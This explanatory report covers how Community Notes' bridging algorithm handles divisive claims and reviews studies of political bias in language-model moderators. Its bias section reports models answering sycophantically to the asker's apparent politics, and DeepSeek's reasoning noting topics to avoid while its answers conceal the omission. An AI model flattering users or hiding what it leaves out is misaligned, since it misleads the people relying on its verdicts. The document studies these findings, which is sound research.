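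The researchers interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie far out on the second line, whereas notes about immigration lie near its middle. The second label is plausible, but nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions, and part of the pattern may come from differences between regions or languages.

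A note might cite the CDC to correct a claim about vaccines. Raters on the left and right who trust the agency may approve of the note, while raters on both sides who distrust the agency may not. The note then looks neutral on the left-right scale, even though it has divided readers by their trust in the CDC.

X rarely shows such notes. The researchers looked at notes that hardly divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings. X had shown 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from it.

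A second line would help explain why these notes failed, though it wouldn't get them shown under the present rule, because their scores are low in both versions of the model. Such a note looks mildly partisan and not very helpful in the model with one line, but adding the second lets an operator see that people at one end of it do find the note helpful. A contributor could then try citing the original studies, which people who distrust the agency might accept.

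An operator that added a second line would have to choose between requiring agreement across both divides, which would hide more notes, and accepting agreement across either one, which would show more.

### Communities divided by religion, language or nation

The viewpoint line comes from ratings, so it doesn't have to match American party politics. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the line with the main political divide in each of 13 countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated each divide from which members of parliament people follow on X. In every country, an account's political position helped predict which side of the line the notes on its posts would fall on. The match was closest in Poland and weakest in Israel. In Japan and Brazil, the line reflected attitudes towards elites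 as well as left and right.

This is good evidence that the method works outside the United States when the dispute follows national politics. It is weaker evidence for an online group whose serious division is between two religions, because the algorithm looks for whatever pattern best explains past ratings, and that pattern may not be religion. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* describes this problem. It comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, and says Meta built its version on X's algorithm. An expert told the Board that contributors in a politically divided country might happen to rate notes according to whether they like a particular football star. The algorithm would then reward agreement between the star's fans and critics.

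Suppose a country has a religious majority and a small minority, and each faith splits evenly between two political parties. Most past notes were about party politics, so the viewpoint line separates raters by party. Someone writes a false note that blames an outbreak on the minority's festival. Of 1,000 raters, the 900 from the majority call it helpful and the 100 from the minority don't.

Approval is 90 percent in both parties, so the model treats the note as neutral. With μ at 0.17 and average leniency, the note scores about 0.73, far above the threshold, and the platform shows it. If the line had separated the faiths instead of the parties, with the majority at +0.8 and the minority at −0.8, the same ratings would have produced a score of about 0.33, and the note would have stayed hidden.

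The filter on raters could make this worse. If members of the minority often vote against notes that the majority likes, their ratings may match the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time. Under the 2022 rules, they would then have no influence on the final scores.

The Oversight Board urges "extreme caution" in countries where a single line can't describe the divisions that drive political violence. It wants Meta to start in places similar to those where it already has data and test the system before going further, rather than exclude all such countries. Before launch, an operator could ask a sample of raters to state their religion or first language and compare approval between the groups. If one group regularly disapproves of notes that pass the threshold, the algorithm is bridging the wrong divide for that community.

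Divisions between languages create a different problem, because people can't rate notes they can't read. *Two Fault Lines* found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X showed 7.8 percent of the Greek notes, compared with 10.9 percent of notes overall. After adjustment for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 percent. Of the ten language groups examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate.

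So the main shortage is of raters. Recruiting more people who read the language would help, and translation might let others take part. Lowering the threshold for small languages would be riskier, because a few organised people can decide the result when the pool of raters is small. Adding Greek readers also wouldn't create agreement between Greek and Turkish readers about a dispute between their countries. To find that agreement, the algorithm needs people from both countries to rate the same notes.

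### Helpfulness and truth

The score measures how helpful a note seems to people on both sides of the divide the algorithm has found, not whether the note is true. Raters consider accuracy as well as tone, clarity and relevance, but raters on both sides can make the same mistake. In 1980, a note saying that stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers would probably have seemed helpful to doctors and patients of every party. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that notes "are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

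A true note can also score badly when one camp rejects it, so an AI moderator shouldn't treat "needs more ratings" as a verdict on a post.

The notes that do appear have been largely accurate on at least one difficult subject. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, John W. Ayers of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the programme's first year under its new name. Reviewers working with an infectious-disease doctor and virologist found 97.5 percent of the sampled notes entirely accurate, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. Another 2 percent were partly accurate, because they dealt with conclusions scientists still debate, and 0.5 percent were wrong.

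The sample contained 205 notes, so 0.5 percent is a single note. The reviewers agreed about accuracy in 96 percent of cases before discussing their differences, as CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reported. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44 percent cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7 percent cited sources such as blogs and tabloids.

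These results show that volunteers can write accurate notes about a politically divisive subject. But one of the researchers said the notes mostly addressed obvious misinformation, and contributors could draw on a large body of vaccine research. Notes about a war or a breaking story may be less accurate. The study also didn't compare bridging with a simple vote, so it can't show how much of the accuracy came from the algorithm rather than the people writing the notes.

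Citing professional fact-checkers doesn't seem to put raters off, even though many Republicans distrust fact-checkers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that American notes citing a fact-check earned helpful status more often than average. These notes earned it 27 percent of the time when their author leaned right and 18 percent when their author leaned left. Note authors may cite fact-checks mainly for claims that are easy to refute, so the citation itself may not be what persuades raters.

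An AI moderator can therefore give considerable weight to a displayed note, especially on a well-studied subject, but should still open the sources it cites. If the note's only source is a blog, agreement between left and right doesn't make the blog reliable.

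## When agreement across camps fails to appear

An AI moderator that looks for a displayed note will usually find none, even on a plainly false post. A note can be missing because raters split along party lines, too few people rated it, it hasn't arrived yet, or nobody wrote one, so its absence doesn't mean the truth of the claim is an open question.

### Election falsehoods without notes

On October 21, 2026, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that 93.1 percent of the false election posts it examined on X carried no note. Only 13 posts had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), which implies a sample of about 188. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reported that posts spreading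 23 of 27 false claims had no notes, so notes addressed only four.

One post in the study said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Neither state has such a rule, as anyone could confirm with the states' election offices. Musk's own account posted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts carried a note.

NewsGuard looked for posts that advanced claims it considered false, rather than drawing posts at random. Its election tracker listed 27 such claims and 382 appearances of them across 12 platforms, 55 percent of them on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). EconoTimes also notes that the news agency AFP, which reported the 93.1 percent figure, didn't explain the calculation. The choice of posts matters because widely seen posts get more people writing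 and rating notes than obscure ones do. The share for all false election posts on X could therefore be higher or lower than 93.1 percent.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. On the website that hosts its *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker*, it advertises reliability ratings and data on false claims to platforms, AI companies and advertisers, who would have less reason to buy them if volunteers did the same work well for free. In a 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said crowdsourcing was unlikely to work on news that people interpret tribally. AFP also has an interest, which it disclosed, because it works for Meta's fact-checking programme.

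Display rates for Community Notes were also low during the 2024 presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reported in *X's crowd-sourced 'Community Notes' fact checks fail to address flood* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, found 209 of 283 misleading posts had accurate notes that were not shown. In a sample described by Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, 29 percent of posts with checkable claims carried a helpful note. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Will Oremus wrote in *The Atlantic* that notes were still failing to address most election falsehoods (quoted in Political Wire, *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X*, 2026).

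### Sixty notes on one rumour

NewsGuard's percentage doesn't show why the notes were missing. A case from Los Angeles is better evidence of the reason, because dozens of people wrote notes and the ratings are public.

After the city's mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, X users claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the rumour to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results feed. The feed added votes for one group of candidates and, 60 seconds later, for the group that included Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and the incumbent, Karen Bass, gained 12,850. Poynter also attributed the rumour to the delay.

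The county's public results contradicted the claim. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's own prosecutor in Los Angeles, contradicted it too. He reviewed the records and said that each candidate had received votes in every update.

Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said that the claim was false and cited sources such as the county's results page. None of the 60 had reached helpful status when DiResta downloaded the data on June 10, and in October DiResta wrote that none had passed.

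The notes had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University tool that separates notes needing more raters from notes whose raters disagree, put nearly all of them in the second group. DiResta concludes that when one party wants to believe a claim, disagreement along party lines can veto a basic fact-check. NoteTracker doesn't show why raters disagreed, and some may have disliked a note's wording or source. But poor wording probably doesn't explain why some 50 accurate notes failed when raters could check the official count with one click.

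The public record settled the claim, so the rumour was a disputed falsehood, not an open question.

The process also held back the wrong notes. Eight of the 60 argued that the rumour was true. Another, which X's AI drafting tool produced, at first confirmed only that the screenshot matched what news sites had displayed, which made the rumour look better founded than it was. An AI moderator that looked only at status would have seen no difference between a note citing the county's figures and a note that offered no proof.

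### A rumour without a public record

In October 2026, X users claimed that James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas who had been absent from the campaign trail, was in a mental institution. FactCheck.org reported that the rumour was false. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) described an analysis that found 605 copied or near-identical posts spreading the rumour, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them.

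By then DiResta had built an AI note writer for election rumours and was approving each draft before submission. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that the bot submitted a note on the hospital claim, while discussing how hard it is to get raters to agree on facts. A single note, whatever its outcome, is much weaker evidence about raters than the 60 in Los Angeles.

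The Talarico rumour is also harder to correct. A county publishes its vote count, but nobody publishes where a candidate spent the week, so a correction usually must rely on statements from the campaign or the hospital. A reader who distrusts both can reject the correction without contradicting any public record. An AI moderator should expect less agreement on such a claim, even when good reporting has shown it is false.

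Each decision on a note matters more because X can show the same note on many posts, and a note that never passes can't help with any of them. In Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*, Keith Coleman, who oversees the programme, says that hundreds of notes had appeared on thousands of posts within a month.

### When nobody writes a note

Volunteers often choose to correct different claims than professionals do. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent carried a corrective note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

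Meta told Mantzarlis, who writes for the news site Indicator, that its system is still new and that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it labelled under its American fact-checking programme. This is compatible with the 3.0 percent figure, since volunteers may write many notes about posts that AFP never examined. That figure also depends on a single fact-checker's choices. An operator that replaced professional fact-checks with notes would still lose nearly all the corrections AFP had supplied.

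A second review, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5 percent of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90 percent of those. Some notes corrected elected politicians, whose posts Meta had barred its professional fact-checkers from flagging. But many notes added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. An AI moderator therefore has to read a note before treating it as a correction.

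Meta publishes only the notes that pass. When an Instagram post has no note, outsiders can't tell whether volunteers ignored the post or wrote a note that raters rejected. X also publishes failed notes, which allowed DiResta to study the Los Angeles rumour.

Even on X, volunteers' attention is uneven. Indicator estimated that only about 13 percent of the notes written in the three days before the 2024 presidential election were about it. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* compared notes with professional fact-checks around the 2024 European Parliament election and found inadequate coverage in at least some countries.

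### Too few ratings, or too late

Even when someone writes a note, it will probably never get a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.8 million notes on X. Raters reached agreement, favourable or unfavourable, on 11.5 percent of them, and the other 88.5 percent still had the status "needs more ratings".

Some of these notes never receive the five ratings that X requires. Others, like those in Los Angeles, have plenty of ratings but too little agreement.

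Posts that get more attention seem more likely to get a published note. Contributors sometimes object that a post is opinion and needs no note. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues expected such posts to have fewer published notes, but 13.9 percent of them had at least one, against 4.9 percent of other posts. One of their explanations is that controversial and widely shared posts attract more raters, so at least one note is more likely to pass. A false claim in a small town's group may fail to attract five raters even if it is easy to refute.

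When a post gets a helpful note, the median delay is 15.3 hours, and the mean is 65.7 hours because some notes take many days. If someone posts "voting has been moved to Wednesday" at 7 a.m. on election day, a note with the median delay would appear shortly after 10 p.m., when polls in most places have closed. These figures leave out posts that never get a helpful note, so the usual wait for a correction is longer than they suggest.

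Raters account for only part of the delay. Half of helpful notes are rated helpful within 6.2 hours of being written, which suggests that a typical post waits longer for someone to write the note than for raters to approve it. Writers need time to find out what happened, and on election day the officials who know are busy running the election. DiResta's bot often can't open state and local government websites because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information.

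Crowds can be slow, but so can professional fact-checkers, who can take up to four days according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues. Because notes take time, an AI moderator can learn almost nothing from the absence of one on a post that is two hours old.

### Notes that appear and then vanish

A note can also pass and later lose its status. X recalculates the score as new ratings arrive, and fixes the status two weeks after the note is written. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, or 10.0 percent, and 13,202 of those later disappeared, so 7 percent of all the notes appeared and stayed up.

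Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about health or politics, and from posts by verified users or people with many followers. Notes about science or the economy were more likely to stay up. Some of the posts where a correction would matter most were therefore more likely to lose their notes.

Chuai and colleagues then looked at the four hours before and after each note appeared. Once X displayed a note, ratings immediately became 39 percent more frequent. The increase was 90 percent for notes that later disappeared and 17 percent for notes that stayed. People whose past ratings had usually agreed with the writer's became more favourable, and people whose ratings had usually disagreed became less favourable. The second group supplied only 7.9 percent of the ratings in the period. When the researchers ran the algorithm again without their ratings, scores rose most for the notes that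 had disappeared.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating explains the losses better than poor quality does. Their evidence is suggestive, but removing critics' ratings would raise the score of a bad note too. They also point out that the notes that disappeared had received more positive than negative ratings after display, but a bridging algorithm is designed to discount a majority that comes mostly from one side. They assessed the quality of the websites notes cited but didn't establish whether each lost note was accurate, so some probably should have been removed.

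The data also can't separate personal bias, ordinary party disagreement and organised manipulation. Coordinated raters can sway the outcome of a note.

An AI moderator should save the evidence a note cites along with the note's status. If a note it relied on later disappears, the moderator should check whether anyone found an error in the evidence, and keep its verdict if nobody did.

### The case for restraint

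Defenders of Community Notes think it is better to show no note on a divisive topic than to lose readers' trust. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate criticised the programme in 2024, Coleman replied that notes are effective because of their quality. If X had shown corrections that only one party accepted, supporters of the other might have begun to dismiss every note, including those about scams and fake videos.

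In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Coleman describes early tests with posts about COVID-19, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. People from across the political spectrum said they appreciated a note correcting someone they generally liked. The tests used mock-ups, and no crowd had to approve the notes first. The tests suggest that many people will accept a correction on a divisive subject once they see it, but they don't show that raters will approve it.

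Notes seem to slow the spread of a post. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which shares fell by about half after a note appeared, while replies and views fell less. They also cite an earlier study by Chuai and colleagues that found a marked reduction in spread. Coleman pointed to research in which people were 60 percent less likely to share posts with notes, and users deleted their own posts 80 percent more often when those posts had notes.

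The benefit of a note depends heavily on when it appears. Suppose a post would get 10,000 shares without a note. If a note appears after 7,000 shares and halves the remaining 3,000, the total falls to 8,500, a 15 percent reduction. If the note appears after 1,000 shares and halves the rest, the total falls to 5,500.

The research also covers only notes that had passed, so it can't show what would have happened if X had displayed the Los Angeles notes without agreement between the camps. They might have slowed the rumour, or Pratt's supporters might have treated them as further proof of a plot. DiResta supports Community Notes but wants it to work alongside professional fact-checking, and Chuai and colleagues suggest that experts take the lead on high-stakes political claims.

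Coleman's argument reasonably defends a high bar for notes that appear in the community's name, but it is no reason to doubt the county's vote count. A platform can decide that a correction isn't yet acceptable to enough people without implying that the correction may be wrong, but readers can't tell the difference from a label like "needs more ratings".

### What a missing note is worth as evidence

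A note's failure to win agreement across camps is weaker evidence about its accuracy than success would be, because accurate notes usually fail too. Suppose contributors write 1,000 notes on a divisive topic, of which 800 are accurate. Raters approve 10 percent of the accurate notes and 1 percent of the inaccurate ones. The platform displays 80 accurate notes and 2 inaccurate ones, so about 98 percent of displayed notes are accurate. Of the 918 notes that stay hidden, 720 are accurate, or about 78 percent.

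A note has an 80 percent chance of being accurate before anyone rates it. Approval across camps raises that to 98 percent, while failure to win approval lowers it only to 78 percent. These results rely on invented approval rates, but failure is weak evidence against a note as long as the great majority of accurate notes also fail.

A displayed note is also good evidence of how people will receive a correction, since raters who usually disagree have already found it helpful. An AI moderator can reuse its wording and sources with some confidence that both camps will listen. If hundreds of raters have deadlocked, the moderator should expect resistance to its correction and explain it more fully. A note with only four ratings provides no evidence about either the claim or the audience.

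When no note is displayed, the moderator has to check the evidence. If a user asks whether Pratt received none of the 24,000 votes, the moderator should say that this is false and link to the county's results.

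## What is known about political bias in models' verdicts

If neither fact-checkers nor raters have settled a claim, an AI moderator has to judge the evidence itself, and a political lean in the model could then tilt the verdict. Researchers have reported such leans many times, usually to the left. But they use the word "bias" for several different things, which an argument about the minimum wage can illustrate:

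- A model has leaning opinions if it tends to answer that the minimum wage should rise.
- It is unequally willing to argue if it writes a strong essay for raising the wage and a feeble one against.
- It applies unequal standards of proof if it accepts "the rise cost no jobs" after one news report, but accepts "the rise cost jobs" only after three studies.
- It has unequal error rates if it gets more verdicts wrong on claims that help one side than on claims that help the other.

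A moderator gives verdicts, so the only political biases that directly affect its work are unequal standards of proof and unequal error rates. A model whose questionnaire answers always favour a higher minimum wage could still judge both sides' statistics correctly, and a model that declines to give any opinion could still require more evidence from one side.

### Opinion questionnaires

Much of the published evidence comes from political questionnaires. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews this work. In 2024 David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, most of which answered left of centre. In 2025 Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models, and all scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. The review objects that researchers borrow these tests from surveys of people and don't examine how models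 behave in practical work.

The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models survey questions along with hints about the asker's politics. Every model's answers moved to the right when the asker seemed conservative and hardly moved when the asker seemed liberal, with the rightward shift at least three times as large as the leftward one in each model. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. On this account, the models answer political questionnaires as if the person asking leans left, so part of their measured left lean comes from the test. Sycophancy would be a separate fault in a moderator, because its verdict could change with the apparent politics of whoever reported the post.

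In research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, users also overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. That perception can make people trust an AI moderator less, even when its verdicts are right.

### Arguing both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both sides equally. The model receives pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing positions, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Another model grades each pair of replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader.

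In Anthropic's comparison of models' even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic treats these four scores as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Newer models have since replaced the leaders. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic ran Claude with the standing instructions from its app but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the results.

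Because an Anthropic model was grading Anthropic's products, the company repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness on 92 percent of individual pairs, and their overall scores correlated at 0.86. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent of pairs.

The graders differed most on Llama 4, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it, or when one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked both kinds of pair down. The graders agreed fairly well on most pairs, but not on whether an evasive answer is fair. A moderator should not be as lenient as GPT-5 here, because "people have different views" is a poor reply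 to a question about a settled fact.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model's verdicts are accurate. Some of the prompts are questions about what research supports a position, and where the research favors one side, an honest pair of answers will favor it too.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores replies one at a time. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded each reply from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It marked replies down if they dismissed the user's view, amplified the user's slant, presented political opinions as the model's own, covered one side more fully or refused without a good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which had scored 0.138. The models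 stayed close to objective on neutral questions and did worse on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. But most ordinary conversations aren't about politics, while the posts that users report to a moderator are often political and angry, so the results on charged questions are a better guide to how a moderator would behave. The test also left out web search, which a moderator needs for many of its verdicts.

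### Standards of proof

If a moderator gathers evidence by first writing the case for and against a claim, its verdict can be affected when it refuses to argue one side more often than the other. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The model refused to write passages supporting some claims, including claims about Donald Trump and COVID-19, far more often than passages criticising them. The system retrieved different documents depending on which kind of passage it used, but its final verdicts stayed largely the same. This is somewhat reassuring, though the result comes from one small model. Without outside evidence, the same model answered "not enough evidence" for nearly half of the claims.

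A moderator can also favour one side by trusting its newspapers more. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested for this, and the updated version of their paper covers nine models from 2024. They gave the models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility between 0 and 1. For 2,683 sites whose audiences had a known political lean in the United States, they subtracted human experts' ratings from the models'. The experts had also rated left-leaning sites higher on average, so a gap between the models' ratings of left- and right-leaning sites wouldn't by itself show that the models were biased.

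Compared with experts' ratings, seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning sites relative to right-leaning ones, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant difference. The experts may have a political lean, which this method would miss. The models also saw only each site's address, so they had to rely on its reputation, and they sometimes mistook one site for another. Five mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Still, a moderator with this lean would accept a left-leaning outlet's report too readily and ask for more evidence when only a right-leaning outlet had the story.

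A model's verdict can also depend on who is speaking. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gave six models identical statements and changed only whether the speaker's job title was male, female or neutral. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, changed its verdict about 23 percent of the time, and Qwen-3 14B about 6 or 7 percent. In every model except GPT-4.1 Mini, the changes had a significant, consistent direction, which makes a model unfair, whereas random changes would make it unreliable. The study tested gender, so it can't show how large the effect of a speaker's party would be.

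An operator's instructions can also introduce political bias. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six open models political personas, short descriptions of a character to play. The models answered a political questionnaire in 200,000 different personas, and for each model the researchers kept 400 personas that produced extreme answers. The models then judged, in those personas, whether posts and memes were hateful.

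Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5 percent of 10,000 text posts when it played economically right-wing, socially authoritarian personas, and 36.7 percent, or 520 more posts, when it played left-wing, libertarian ones. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 79 and 78 percent respectively, because the left-wing personas caught more hateful posts but also flagged more harmless ones. In a further test on abuse aimed at political groups, the personas tended to protect their own side.

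These results carry over only partly to judgments of truth. Whether a post is hateful depends partly on values, so a persona can affect that judgment more than a judgment about the date of an election. Civelli and colleagues also cite an earlier study that tried 162 roles on factual tasks and found no improvement over prompts without a role. But a moderator needs judgment to decide whether a true figure lacks context or whether anyone has shown that one thing caused another, and a persona could shift its threshold there in the same way. An operator might create a persona by accident, for instance by telling the model to act like a typical member of a conservative forum. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the change.

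### Error rates on factual claims

Operators most need to know whether a model's mistakes hurt one side more than another, but there is little evidence on this. A direct test would take claims that help each side and are known to be true or false, then count separately for each side how often the model labels true claims false and how often it misses false ones. The closest experiments measure something slightly different.

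*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* built one fact-checking bot to lean left and another to lean right, and restricted each to its own set of websites. In both studies, the two bots labelled most headlines correctly, and the right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate. The permitted websites explain part of that difference, so the result doesn't show that right-leaning instructions alone make a model worse at judging facts. It also doesn't show which side's claims an ordinary model gets wrong.

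*Do language models favor their home countries?* asked models to rate several world leaders and tested whether they agreed with false statements about them. When GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek rated a leader more favourably, they agreed more with falsehoods that flattered that leader. The pattern was weaker for falsehoods that attacked a leader. GPT-4o mini rarely agreed with those, and DeepSeek withheld answers to some. A moderator with the same pattern would stop false attacks on politicians but might let through invented achievements of politicians it rated highly.

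### Does truth lean left?

Training a model to tell the truth could also give it a political lean. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. Their four datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and very simple facts about the world. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with each pair on the same topic.

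Left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of four datasets and three model sizes, and larger models usually leaned further left. Fulay and colleagues looked for simple explanations. Before training, they removed political material, which made up about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others. They also trained a crude model that saw only runs of up to three words. It leaned similarly on the dataset of very simple facts, so quirks of wording may explain the result there, but it showed no clear pattern on the other three.

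The lean may come from biased data, either in the truth datasets or in the text the underlying models were first trained on. It could also arise because one side's claims are more often true on some topics, so a model that learns to rate true statements higher will also rate that side's statements higher.

The results by topic show that facts can't be the whole explanation for the lean. A lean driven by facts should be strong on climate change, where one side's politicians have often disputed the scientific findings, but the truth-trained models' extra lean on that topic was too small to be significant. The models leaned furthest left on labour unions, and they preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. People disagree about all three subjects largely because of their values. The experiment is also better treated as history than as a measurement of today's systems,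 because its largest truth-trained model had only 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) proposes that the aims of alignment training also pull a model to the left. "Inevitability" seems too strong, because Fulay and colleagues found that ordinary reward models, trained on human preferences, also preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes.

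Each of the two main readings may be right about different topics. An operator therefore can't treat every correction that hurts one side as bias, since that side may have posted more falsehoods. Nor can the operator defend a politically slanted opinion by calling it a fact.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance for putting these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't bind platforms that run AI moderators. But developers sell similar models to the government and to platforms, and they have a commercial reason to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported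 that Anthropic highlighted Claude's neutrality just as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

The two principles can conflict when the buyer disputes the facts. A model that accurately describes the evidence on vaccines and autism, or on the origin of COVID-19, might look biased to an administration whose web pages depart from that evidence.

### Other languages and countries

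Most of these studies cover American politics in English, and a model's political leaning can change with both the country and the language. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* cites a 2025 study in which models' political orientation shifted significantly with the language of the question.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* compared DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o mini, xAI's Grok and the French model Mistral. DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, more highly than the other three did, and its ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese. But it still rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. Grok gave Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, very high ratings, although xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was publicly criticising him at the time. An operator therefore can't predict a model's political bias from its country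 of origin or its owner's opinions.

Such differences can come from training text, because newspapers in different languages describe the same events differently, or from rules that a developer adds later. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, its visible reasoning regularly mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. Its final answers didn't mention these topics, so a user who read only the answer would not have known that the model had left anything out.

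These differences matter when one model moderates groups in several languages. Suppose a Russian-speaking group and a Ukrainian-speaking group report the same claim about the war. If the model reaches different verdicts in the two languages, each group may conclude that the moderator favors the other side. The operator can catch some of these cases by translating a sample of posts and comparing the verdicts before anyone sees those verdicts.

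### Simulated communities

Politically mixed crowds are slow and often too small, so an operator might use a model to simulate one. The operator could ask the model to rate a correction as a Democrat and then as a Republican, and treat approval from both as agreement between the parties. This works only if the model accurately predicts how real members of each party would respond.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) designed checks for using LLMs to simulate people's opinions in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* They asked seven models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and three versions of GPT-3.5, to rate on a six-point scale how much a claim could harm particular groups. Each model answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person. No model passed every check.

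If men rate a claim's harm at 2 and women rate it at 4, the average for everyone must lie between 2 and 4. Neumann and colleagues tested whether models' ratings meet this constraint, using four models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the prompt. Only 13 of the 64 combinations met the standard of keeping the average in range for at least 80 percent of claims.

Another check compared the simulated answers with a small survey of real people. On claims about abortion, women in the survey rated the harm about 1.8 points higher than men did. One version of GPT-3.5 simulated a gap of 3.4 points, while GPT-4 simulated a gap of less than 0.1. Exaggerating such differences would lead a moderator to treat an obvious falsehood as disputed. If the model misses real differences instead, its answers will show agreement that doesn't exist, and the operator won't expect half the forum to reject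 the correction.

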